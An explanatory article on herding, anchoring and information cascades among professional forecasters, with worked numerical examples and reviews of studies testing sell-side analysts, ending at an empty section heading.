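# Herding and anchoring in institutional forecasts of transformative technology

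## What are herding and anchoring, and how do they differ from honest agreement?

Herding and anchoring both leave a forecast too close to a number already in circulation. A forecaster who herds publishes a figure closer to other people's figures than the forecaster's own evidence justifies. A forecaster who anchors starts from some number and adjusts it too little. Economists have studied herding mostly among financial forecasters, and much of the classic work on anchoring comes from psychologists' experiments. Both matter to readers of forecasts about transformative technology because such forecasts tend to come in batches.

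Suppose ten institutions estimate what companies will spend on artificial intelligence in 2030, and their estimates are close together. The reader has ten pieces of evidence if each institution did its own work, but something closer to one if nine of them based their estimates on the tenth. The published numbers can be identical in both cases, and intuition is a poor guide to which case applies. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people feel most confident in a prediction when the inputs behind it agree. Redundant inputs tend to agree more than independent ones of the same quality, so they inspire more confidence even though they give less accurate predictions.

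### Who publishes the forecasts

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and publish company forecasts and stock recommendations for investors. Brokerages usually do not charge for this research, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerages earn money from it indirectly, through the trading commissions it generates and the investment-banking business it can attract.

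Consultancies sell advice, and some run research arms that publish for the public. The directors of the McKinsey Global Institute, which belongs to McKinsey, are senior partners of the consultancy, and several also serve its clients. Market research firms sell the research itself, mostly by subscription. Gartner, one of the largest, took in $6.5 billion in 2025, including $5.1 billion from the segment that sells its research and advice, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. More than three-quarters of that segment's contracts run for several years. Gartner's clients include companies deciding which AI tools to buy and the vendors selling them, and it advises the vendors on product choices and pricing.

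International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the International Energy Agency answer to member governments, which task them with monitoring the world economy or the energy system. Expert panels are more temporary. A government or research group convenes one to answer a specific question, and the panel may produce an agreed text or a range of individual answers.

A single published average can blend several of these types. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, uses a long-running poll with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. Most work at investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, but consultancies such as Oxford Economics and several research institutes also contribute.

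### The best forecast, and two ways to miss it

The consensus forecast is the mean or median of the forecasts published for one quantity at a given time. Despite its name, it doesn't require forecasters to agree. If half of them predict 50 and half predict 150, the mean is still 100.

Forecasters use both private and shared information. Private information is what one forecaster knows or has worked out and the others have not, such as the results of a survey of data-center builders that a bank ran and kept to itself. Shared information is evidence that several forecasters use, such as a company's published accounts or a widely read market report. An error in shared information affects the forecasts of everyone who uses it.

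Suppose the consensus forecast is 100, and one forecaster's separate work, which is exactly as reliable as the consensus, points to 120. The best forecast is 110, because it gives equal weight to the forecaster's own work and to what everyone else knows. Publishing either 100 or 120 would ignore one of the two.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, give the general rule:

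best forecast = h × private estimate + (1 − h) × consensus

Here h is the precision of the private estimate divided by the combined precision of the private estimate and the consensus, where precision is one over the variance of the error. If the two are equally reliable, h is 0.5 and the best forecast is 110. If the private estimate were three times as precise as the consensus, h would be 0.75 and the best forecast would be 115. The rule assumes that the errors in the two numbers are unrelated. If the errors overlap, for example because the private estimate drew on a report that the consensus already reflects, 110 is still the best forecast when the two are equally reliable, but it is less accurate than the forecaster would think.

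Chen and Jiang compare k, the weight a forecaster actually puts on private information, with h, the weight the forecaster should put on it. Herding means publishing a forecast closer to the others' than one's own information justifies. A forecaster who publishes 104 is herding, having used a weight of 0.2 where 0.5 was right. Anti-herding, or exaggeration, means publishing a forecast further from the others' than that information justifies. A forecaster who publishes 118 is exaggerating, having used a weight of 0.9. Either can be deliberate, since a forecaster's pay and reputation may depend on more than accuracy.

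The word "herding" is often used more loosely than it is here. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) begins with the broad sense, in which people herd whenever many of them, each deciding alone, do similar things at about the same time. In that sense, a forecaster who moves from 120 to 110 after seeing the consensus has herded. In the narrower sense used here, that forecaster has learned from the consensus, and only the further move from 110 to 104 is herding.

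### Anchoring

A forecaster can herd only when there are other forecasters, but can anchor on any starting number, such as their own earlier figure, a recent value or another institution's estimate.

In the original demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the starting numbers had no bearing on the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

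People can anchor on their own partial calculations. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward by far too little. This case is perhaps closer to technology forecasting than one where the anchor comes from outside, because an analyst often has only a few years of early growth and has to extrapolate far beyond them.

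The same habit may shrink the ranges that forecasters put around their figures. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave a low and a high value that should have enclosed the truth 98 percent of the time. In most of these studies, the truth fell outside the range for about 30 percent of the questions. They argued that this happens partly because people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

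Unlike a number on a wheel, a forecaster's anchor, such as last year's figure or a rival's estimate, usually contains real information and deserves some weight. Anchoring means giving it too much. In the example above, a forecaster who starts at 100, looks at evidence for 120 and moves up by 4 instead of 10 has anchored on the consensus and arrives at the same 104 that a deliberate herder would publish. How the forecaster got there matters for the remedy, because a change in pay might cure a deliberate herder but would probably do little for someone who doesn't realize that the starting number is still influencing the forecast.

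### Agreement without either

Ten forecasters can also honestly reach nearly the same number, and all be wrong, without herding or anchoring. Suppose all ten have read one market report that puts the quantity at 110. None has looked at the others' forecasts, each gives the report the weight it deserves, and all ten publish something between 108 and 112. If the report's author misread a survey and the true figure is 80, all ten forecasts are too high because they relied on the same report.

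The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses Bayes' rule to examine how much agreement among experts is worth as evidence. Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. If an expert endorses a claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, the endorsement should double a listener's odds that the claim is true. An equally good expert who works independently doubles the odds again, and ten such experts multiply them by 1,024. But if nine of the ten are disciples who believe whatever the tenth, their teacher, believes, they will agree with the teacher whether the claim is true or false. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence, and all ten endorsements together only double the odds.

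A follower who always agrees with a teacher adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Neither does one who agrees 80 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether the teacher is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds evidence only if the person is more likely to agree when the teacher is right than when the teacher is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The person may reach the conclusion independently of the teacher, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or the person may listen to the teacher's reasons, look for flaws the teacher had not considered, and agree only if the reasons hold up.

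In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement does seem to count in at least one ordinary case. If a careful bank has five market reports and chooses to rely on one, that choice is some evidence in the report's favor, even if the bank copies the figure without checking it. This is still much weaker evidence than a fresh estimate would be, and a reader seldom knows how carefully the bank chose.

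Goldman adds that even when neither of two experts influences the other, people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third expert or group. A novice should therefore not assume by default that experts' views, including institutional forecasts, are independent.

### Why agreement cannot identify its own cause

The same ten forecasts, all between 102 and 106, could arise in several ways. The forecasters may have worked separately and found evidence that pointed to about 104. They may have read the same report. They may have private evidence for 120 but have moved their forecasts toward a consensus of 100, which is herding. Or they may have started from last year's figure of 100 and adjusted too little, which is anchoring.

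Jegadeesh and Kim illustrate the difficulty with the mutual funds that invested heavily in technology stocks in the late 1990s. The managers may have weighed the information available at the time, including one another's purchases, and honestly expected unprecedented growth, or they may have thought the stocks overpriced and bought because their peers were buying. An observer can see the purchases but can't see the managers' motives or what they knew.

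Chen and Jiang show that distance from the consensus is an unreliable measure of a forecaster's independence, because a forecaster who herds can be further from the consensus than one who exaggerates. Suppose a small brokerage and a large research firm both face a consensus of 100, and both have private work pointing to 120. The brokerage's work is thin and deserves a weight of only one tenth, so its best forecast is 102, and if it publishes 104 it is exaggerating. The research firm's work deserves a weight of one half, so its best forecast is 110, and if it publishes 106 it is herding. In the earnings forecasts that Chen and Jiang studied, the abler analysts were further from the consensus but overweighted their private information less. To tell herding, exaggeration and honest forecasting apart, researchers need evidence beyond the forecasts, usually the outcomes, which for a new technology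 may be ten years away.

### Better forecasts, worse average

Herding toward the consensus often makes an individual forecaster more accurate, but it can also make the average of all the forecasts less accurate.

In the running example, ten forecasters each have a private estimate with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10, and their errors are unrelated. All ten see the same earlier consensus, whose typical error is also 10. The table shows what happens as they put more weight on their own evidence.

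| Behavior of all ten | Weight on own evidence | Figure from a forecaster whose evidence points to 120 | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 0.2 | 104 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Best individual forecast | 0.5 | 110 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Anti-herding | 0.9 | 118 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Ignoring the consensus | 1.0 | 120 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Individually, even herders forecast more accurately than people who ignore the consensus. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and herders all share most of the consensus's error, so their average is hardly better than any one of their forecasts. Even ten people who each give the consensus the weight that makes their own forecast most accurate produce a worse average than ten who never looked at it, because half of the consensus's error is in every one of their forecasts. Readers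 can't remove the old consensus from the average because they don't know how much weight each forecaster gave it.

Forecasters who exaggerate their differences from the consensus, a practice called anti-herding, tend to be less accurate. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding among forecasters of housing starts, and stronger anti-herding was associated with lower accuracy in Canada and the United States. *Forecasting US car sales and car registrations in Japan* has a similar result: forecasters who herded were more accurate than those who anti-herded.

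Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how seeing other people's forecasts affects the accuracy of the consensus on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the page of existing forecasts from randomly chosen users and asked for a blind forecast. They matched each blind forecast with one that another user had made at about the same time with the page in view. Users who could see the page were more accurate on average, but their consensus was less accurate. The researchers then restored the page and let the blind users revise their forecasts. Across the 13 stocks in the pilot, the blind consensus beat the revised one ten times, lost twice and tied once. The sample was small, but the result convinced Estimize to make its whole platform blind in November 2015. According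 to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57 percent of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64 percent of the time when they could not.

Da and Huang use the term "herding" loosely. Most of the behavior they observed was not herding by the narrow definition, because Estimize users on average gave their private information more weight than was best for the accuracy of their individual forecasts. Even so, seeing other people's forecasts made their consensus less accurate.

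## Why would a professional forecaster move toward the others, or away from them?

Forecasters can copy one another even when they all want to be right and nobody rewards them for agreeing. Banerjee (1992, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*) independently modeled how this happens. In their models, people choose one after another, and each person sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

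### Information cascades

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with financial analysts who decide one after another whether to recommend a stock. The stock is equally likely to be good or bad. Each analyst has a private signal, such as the result of their own research, that is right 70 percent of the time.

The first analyst has only their own signal and follows it. If it is favorable, they recommend the stock, and the second analyst can infer the signal from the recommendation. If the second analyst's signal is also favorable, they recommend the stock too. If it is unfavorable, it cancels the first and returns the odds to even, and we assume the second analyst then follows their own signal.

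If the first two analysts both recommend the stock, the third knows that both signals were favorable. The probability that the stock is good is now

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

An unfavorable signal would cancel one of the two favorable ones and lower the probability to 0.7, still well above one half. The third analyst therefore recommends the stock whatever their own signal is. The fourth learns nothing from that recommendation, so they are in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows. In the resulting information cascade, every later recommendation rests on the same two signals.

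Both of those signals are wrong in 0.09 / 0.58, or about 15.5 percent, of cascades. That is better than one analyst working alone, who is wrong 30 percent of the time, but a majority of 21 analysts who had never seen one another's choices would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time. The figure depends on what analysts do when the odds are even. In the original version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, analysts toss a coin, so a second recommendation is weaker evidence and about 25 percent of cascades settle on the wrong answer.

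A slightly better-informed first analyst can make the group less accurate. If the first analyst's signals are right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, the second analyst should defer to the first even if their own signal disagrees. Everyone then relies on the first analyst's signal instead of on two signals, and the group is wrong 29 percent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call such an analyst a fashion leader.

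Banerjee gives the most extreme illustration, in which 100 people choose between two neighboring restaurants. General opinion slightly favors restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private evidence for B. The one person with evidence for A chooses first and goes there. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so the second person follows general opinion and also goes to A. So do the other 98. Each follower acts sensibly, but their choice doesn't reveal their own evidence to later people. Banerjee shows that people might all agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, much like the blind forecasts on Estimize.

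People in a cascade are justified in following the others, given their information, so they are not herding in the narrow sense. But they have little reason to be confident, because they know the cascade rests on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence, no better than a single analyst's signal, can be enough to break it. The model therefore predicts long periods of agreement followed by abrupt reversals.

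The cascade model applies less well to numerical forecasts. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in a 2021 survey that cascades usually don't occur when people can choose any number on a continuous scale, because small differences in private evidence then produce small differences in their choices. An analyst who publishes 108 instead of 112 therefore reveals something about their evidence. The strict model fits buy-or-sell recommendations, or decisions about whether to take a technology seriously, better than estimates of spending in 2030. A milder effect may still occur with numbers, in which each new forecaster gives more weight to the public record as it grows, and each new forecast adds less information.

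### Being wrong together

Reputational herding comes from trying to look right, whereas everyone in a cascade is trying to be right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who copy others' investments and ignore their own information to protect their standing in the labor market. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011) summarize the key assumption that able people see parts of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Bad luck therefore tends to mislead able people together.

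A small calculation shows what this does to a dissenter. Suppose two analysts each have an even chance of being able. Able analysts all see the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the rest might as well toss coins. Employers take each call as an honest report of what the analyst saw. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule gives these ratings:

| The analyst was | The colleague was | Chance that the analyst is able |
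|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65% |
| Right | Wrong | 53% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 46% |
| Wrong | Right | 13% |

Now suppose the analyst has heard the colleague's call and has a contrary signal, and the two are equally likely to be right. Repeating the colleague's call gives an expected rating of 56 percent, and dissenting gives 33 percent, because being right alone gives a rating only slightly higher than being wrong together, while being wrong alone gives a very low one. Even employers who understand this can't infer the analyst's signal, because an analyst who always repeats the colleague's call does so whatever the signal is.

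Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) later noted, in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, that reputational herding can arise without the assumption about shared signals. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, similarly predicted herding in earnings forecasts. In Trueman's model, as Jegadeesh and Kim describe it, analysts' pay depends on how able their clients think they are, so weaker analysts stay close to forecasts already announced to pass for stronger ones.

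*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why concern for reputation can pull a forecaster toward the consensus even when there are no colleagues to copy. In the earlier example, the consensus is 100, equally reliable private work points to 120, and the best forecast is 110. Clients who see 110 and assume the forecaster is honest can infer that the private work pointed to 120. But the forecaster expects the truth to be about 110, so private evidence of 120 will probably look like a miss. If the forecaster publishes 105 instead, clients will infer private evidence of 110, which makes the forecaster seem better informed.

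This works only on clients who don't expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once clients allow for the forecaster's wish to seem well informed, forecasts can no longer convey everything the forecaster knows. In the simplest equilibrium, clients can learn whether the forecaster's evidence lies above or below the consensus, but not how far.

### Being right alone

Some forecasters compete for a prize. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, has typically rewarded the most accurate economist in its twice-yearly survey with a write-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a contest in which the closest forecast wins everything and those who tie share the prize. A forecast of 110 has the best chance of being right in the running example, but many rivals will be near it because all of them start from the same consensus. Moving slightly further out barely lowers the chance of winning and noticeably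 reduces the number of people who would share the prize. All the forecasters reason this way, and they settle on giving their own evidence a weight of

(√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

where r is the precision of the private evidence divided by the precision of the consensus. The table compares this with the honest weight and with the weight of a forecaster who cares about reputation and whose clients assume honesty. The private evidence points to 120 and the consensus is 100 throughout.

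| Motive | Weight on own evidence, if as precise as the consensus | Forecast | Weight on own evidence, if one-ninth as precise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 110 | 0.10 | 102 |
| Reputation | 0.25 | 105 | 0.01 | 100.2 |
| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 112.4 | 0.28 | 105.6 |

Both distortions are proportionally larger when forecasters have little private evidence. The contest then leads them to give that evidence nearly three times the weight it deserves, and concern for reputation leads them to give it only a tenth of the weight it deserves. Forecasts of a new technology are probably closer to this case, since few forecasters know much that the others don't.

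In an earlier contest model, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), forecasters have no private evidence, only the same public information. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that with very many contestants, the forecasts spread out until they match the whole range of outcomes that the public information allows. The spread of forecasts alone therefore can't prove that forecasters did independent research or that they copied each other.

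### Which pull is stronger

Many forecasters want both a sound reputation and a prize. Marinovic and colleagues modeled the two motives together and found that forecasters report honestly only if the motives happen to cancel exactly. They fitted the model to forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their own information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have been best for accuracy, so the desire to win a prize seemed to dominate.

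Other explanations fit the same numbers. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident forecasters would behave the same way, and that the method may overstate the exaggeration if forecasters start from different beliefs about the economy. They also compared the forecasts with those in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters. If forecasters exaggerate to get publicity, anonymous forecasts should be closer together, but they were even more spread out. This counts against the contest explanation but may not rule it out, because forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same figures they have prepared for publication.

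Career stage could move a forecaster in either direction. As Jegadeesh and Kim point out, the models of Scharfstein and Stein and of Trueman imply that people with weak reputations herd more. In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, newcomers exaggerate their differences from others to look talented. Older managers in the model become reluctant to change course, because a large revision suggests that their earlier judgment was poor.

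How far forecasters depart from the consensus depends largely on what they know about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that concern for accuracy makes forecasters cautious when they don't know how good their information is, and bold when they have a good enough idea of its quality. Good private evidence justifies larger departures from the consensus, so a large departure can signal talent. If forecasters learn their ability over a career, this would make the young cautious and the old bold, the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's prediction. The measurements for stock analysts, which the next section covers, are also mixed.

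In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers are judged on their decisions alone, before anyone sees the outcome. Someone who forecasts the state of a technology in 2040 and hopes for promotion in 2028 is in the same position, which could reward boldness. But Marinovic and colleagues conclude that forecasters who don't know their own ability would repeat the consensus if they cared only about reputation and the outcome never became visible. A distant forecast horizon removes a check on both exaggerated boldness and conformity, and readers can't determine from theory alone which to expect.

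### What different institutions gain

The tests that Marinovic and colleagues review mostly cover stock analysts and macroeconomic forecasters, whose results arrive often enough for researchers to compare them. Applying the models to consultancies, official bodies and think tanks means inferring from how those institutions earn money and reputation.

Sell-side analysts have reasons to move both toward other forecasters and away from them, because their reputations with investors matter and published rankings reward the best analysts. Brokerages also have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts, which can bring in investment-banking business and trading commissions and keep company managers willing to talk. Marinovic and colleagues cite work by Hong and Kubik, who found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers even after allowing for accuracy. This optimism is distinct from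 herding and exaggeration, and it can push every forecast in the same direction, in which case averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the bias.

A consultancy that sells projects has a similar reason for optimism. A client who reads that a technology will transform an industry may pay for help in preparing. The consultancy may also want a figure striking enough for newspapers to repeat. In the models, a forecaster has to be right to win the contest, whereas publicity comes on the day of the report, years before the outcome, so the consultancy has less to discourage it from exaggerating. But clients might distrust a figure far outside the range that other firms have published. The consultancy may therefore choose a number toward the high end of that range, though this is a guess from incentives.

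Market research firms such as Gartner sell their forecasts and rankings directly, so a reputation for careful work matters more to them. Williams and Pollock (2015), in *Industry Analysts*, found that Gartner used formal methods and internal reviews to make its rankings of technology vendors defensible. An analyst who has to defend a number to reviewers and paying clients may well prefer one that other sources support, as the reputational model predicts. Gartner also sells to vendors, which could make it somewhat more optimistic about the size of their markets.

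Official bodies don't need to sell projects, but they do have to explain themselves to their member governments when an unusual forecast turns out to be wrong. If everyone else was wrong too, they can blame an unforeseeable shock. The reputational model therefore predicts that their forecasts will stay close to the consensus. Politics may make their forecasts more optimistic, since governments in office benefit when the public expects the economy to do well.

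Think tanks compete for attention and funding. The contest model predicts that they will exaggerate when a distinctive claim wins both. When funders already hold a view, think tanks are under pressure to support it, and several with similar funders may agree for that reason alone.

A cascade can form on an expert panel if members speak in turn, especially if the most eminent speaks first. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority.

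### When forecasts influence the outcome

The basic models assume that forecasts can't change what they predict. That assumption is reasonable for weather but less so for technology, because buyers and sellers read the forecasts before deciding what to do.

Williams and Pollock studied Gartner and other industry analysts, who research technology markets for buyers and vendors. They spent more than 100 hours observing analysts with clients and vendors at conferences, and interviewed more than 20 analysts as well as technology companies and their customers. Gartner was by then about six times the size of its nearest rival. Company technology chiefs used such research to plan their strategies, and purchasing teams used it to choose between systems costing millions of pounds. Vendors and investment analysts read it too, so a bank's forecast and Gartner's may share more evidence than they appear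 to.

Pollock and Williams developed the argument in a 2016 book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*. According to Christopher May's review for the LSE, they argue that predictions can become almost self-fulfilling if analysts push them hard and widely enough. Analysts describe where a technology is heading, speed up or slow its adoption through their assessments, and point out opportunities that change its course. They also help set the criteria by which others judge it. For example, Gartner's "Magic Quadrant" places vendors on a grid by ability to execute and completeness of vision, so buyers who use it accept those criteria.

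The same could happen with a forecast of total demand. If Gartner predicts that most large companies will soon buy a certain kind of software, managers may budget for it and vendors may hurry to build it. Sales would then rise partly because of the prediction, so a rival forecaster who foresees this has an honest reason to move toward Gartner's figure. Observation and interviews can show how such influence works, but they don't measure its size. It is also easier to see how a ranking could shift sales between vendors than how a forecast could raise total spending, since a buyer persuaded by the forecast still has to find the money.

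## Do sell-side analysts herd, and how can anyone tell?

In theory, analysts have reasons both to stay close to one another and to stand apart, so only data can show which tendency is stronger. Commercial databases hold hundreds of thousands of sell-side earnings forecasts, each with a date and an analyst code, and companies report the actual earnings soon afterwards. Even with this much data, researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Most early studies found herding. Later studies of earnings forecasts that accounted for shared information mostly found anti-herding, but researchers still find herding in stock recommendations and when they use some newer research designs.

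### The early evidence

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested the reputational models' prediction that analysts with more to lose stay closer to the consensus. They found that poor forecasts and bold ones hurt the careers of inexperienced analysts more than those of experienced analysts, and that the inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

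In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classed an earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and the consensus was $1.10, a new forecast of $1.15 or $0.95 would be bold, and one of $1.05 would be herding. Analysts with more experience, a more accurate record or a larger employer were more likely to be bold, while those who followed many industries were less likely.

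Welch (2000) found, as Jegadeesh and Kim recount, that analysts who changed a stock recommendation moved toward the consensus more often than away from it. A change by one analyst also tended to precede changes in the same direction by the next two. But Welch could not see the information reaching the analysts, and acknowledged that they might have been responding separately to the same news.

### Why clustering is weak evidence

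The same doubt applies to every study that infers herding only from how close forecasts are to one another. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) lists several ways in which analysts who never copy can appear to herd. They may have similar information, or they may all be too optimistic. An unexpected shock shortly before the results, such as a sudden fall in demand, can make them all miss in the same direction. They may also be forecasting a different quantity from the one the database records, such as earnings before a one-off charge instead of after it.

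Distance from the consensus also depends on how much an analyst knows, as the first section explained. Chen and Jiang put this in a formula, where h is again the weight that private information deserves and k the weight it gets:

average squared distance from the consensus = (h / p) × (k / h)²

Here p is the precision of the consensus. For an honest forecaster, k equals h, and the average squared distance is h / p. Suppose the typical error of the consensus is 10, so p is 1/100. An honest analyst whose private work deserves a weight of 0.5 will typically be about 7 away from the consensus, and one whose work deserves a weight of 0.1 will be about 3 away.

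Honest forecasting would therefore produce the pattern that Clement and Tse found if experienced analysts at large brokerages know more than the rest. Hong and colleagues' evidence on careers suggests that inexperienced analysts have a motive to herd, but they may also stay near the consensus because they have little to add to it.

Da and Huang got around the problem in an experiment on Estimize by hiding the other forecasts. Researchers can't do that with Wall Street analysts, so they have looked for evidence in the outcomes.

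### A test that uses the outcome

The test in *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) treats an honest forecast as the forecaster's median estimate, so the outcome should be as likely to fall above it as below it. This should hold whether the forecast is higher or lower than the consensus, because the forecaster could see the consensus and has already allowed for it.

In the running example, the consensus is 100 and the best forecast is 110. If errors follow a bell curve, the outcome exceeds 110 half the time. It will exceed a herder's forecast of 104 about 80 percent of the time and fall below an exaggerator's forecast of 118 about 87 percent of the time.

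A researcher can test for herding without knowing what private work any analyst did. The researcher calculates the share of forecasts above the earlier consensus that turned out higher than the outcome, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turned out lower than the outcome, then averages the two shares. A score of about 0.5 means no bias toward or away from the consensus, a lower score means herding, and a higher score means anti-herding.

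The table gives invented counts for 1,000 forecasts in two different years.

| | Forecasts above the consensus | Of these, higher than the outcome | Forecasts below the consensus | Of these, lower than the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 220 (55%) | 0.575 |
| Year with a bad shock | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 140 (35%) | 0.575 |

In the second year, a recession lowered every company's earnings after the analysts had published. Forecasts above the consensus were then far too high, and many below it were too high as well. The share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high rose by 20 points, the share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low fell by 20, and the average of the two shares did not change. General optimism and a mismatch in the definition of earnings cancel out in the same way. Counting all 1,000 forecasts together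 instead would have given 58 percent in the first year and 62 percent in the second, so the recession would have been mistaken for extra exaggeration.

Both the herders and the exaggerators in the first section's table would depart widely from a score of 0.5. The herders, who gave their own evidence a weight of 0.2 when it deserved 0.5, would score about 0.33, and the exaggerators, who gave it 0.9, would score about 0.71.

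The test has weaknesses. Common shocks cancel out exactly only when analysts are honest. If analysts are biased, a large common shock moves the score toward 0.5 and hides some of the bias. Naujoks and colleagues add that the score can mislead if companies adjust their reported earnings to match the forecasts. Anchoring can also look like herding, because forecasters who start from the last reported earnings and adjust gradually toward the right answer will tend to score below 0.5 even if they never look at one another's forecasts. In Naujoks and colleagues' sample as a whole, the forecasts tracked the coming earnings more closely than the last reported ones, which suggests that this kind of anchoring was not driving their result.

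### Earnings forecasts: too far apart

Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to US earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found strong anti-herding. Forecasts above the consensus tended to overshoot actual earnings, and forecasts below it tended to undershoot them.

Zitzewitz (2001) had already reached the same conclusion by a different method, regressions on US forecasts from 1993 to 1999. Analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. If the consensus was 100, an analyst with little private evidence whose best forecast was 102 would have published about 105. The contest model in the previous section would produce a factor this large if analysts' private evidence were roughly one-sixth as precise as the consensus.

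Chen and Jiang studied nearly 1.4 million quarterly forecasts from 1985 to 2001 and found milder exaggeration on average. For each extra dollar a forecast was above the consensus, it overshot the outcome by an extra 19 cents. By their formula, analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 1.2, half the factor Zitzewitz found.

Their average combines two opposite results. When analysts went above the consensus, they overshot by 75 cents for each dollar of deviation. When they went below it, they did not go low enough. Analysts exaggerated good news and held back bad news, so by the narrow definition they were anti-herding in the first case and herding in the second. Chen and Jiang also counted how often a forecast that was above the consensus was also above the outcome, and how often one below the consensus was also below the outcome. The shares were 67.4 percent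 and 41.2 percent, respectively. Across all forecasts, the share was 50.6 percent, which makes analysts look almost perfectly honest. Averaging the two shares, as Bernhardt and colleagues do, gives 54.3 percent.

Chen and Jiang tested whether analysts exaggerated because of overconfidence or incentives. Overconfidence should make analysts exaggerate more after a run of good forecasts, regardless of their true ability. They did exaggerate more when they had a good track record, but among analysts with similar records, the more able ones exaggerated less. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can bring the brokerage more commissions. Their forecasts were more skewed toward good news when their employer had an underwriting relationship with the company. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives mattered more than psychological bias, although their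 measures of ability and incentive are indirect.

The German replication by Naujoks and colleagues covers 77,279 annual earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 61.7 percent were higher than actual earnings, and of those below it, 54.9 percent were lower. The score was 0.583. If the analysts' private evidence was as reliable as the consensus, that score corresponds to giving the private evidence a weight of about 0.63 instead of the correct 0.5. In the running example, an analyst would publish 112.7 instead of 110. The contest model predicts a very similar 112.4, but the match may be luck because nobody knows how reliable the private evidence was.

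The score was above 0.5 in all twelve years. It was higher for companies with many analysts, at 0.610 for those followed by more than 45 and 0.564 for those followed by 20 or fewer. Bernhardt and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in the United States. If later analysts were giving up their own judgment and joining a cascade, the score should fall below 0.5 late in the year. It stayed above 0.5, though it fell from 0.556 for the second analyst to forecast to 0.524 for the last. Naujoks and colleagues suspect that part of this decline came from optimism fading as the results approached.

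Their most useful result for readers of technology forecasts concerns the Neuer Markt, the German stock exchange's segment for young growth companies during the dot-com boom. Analysts' earnings forecasts for these companies were too far from the consensus, as they were for other companies, even though popular accounts blamed the analysts for following the herd.

Analysts who anti-herd can still make poor forecasts with correlated errors. In 1998, 83 percent of all forecasts in the German sample were higher than actual earnings. Among forecasts above the consensus, the share was 86 percent, and even among those below it, only 18.5 percent were too low. The score for that year was 0.523, the lowest in the sample but still in the anti-herding range, so analysts were exaggerating their differences from one another even though most of their forecasts erred in the same direction.

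### Anchoring on the industry

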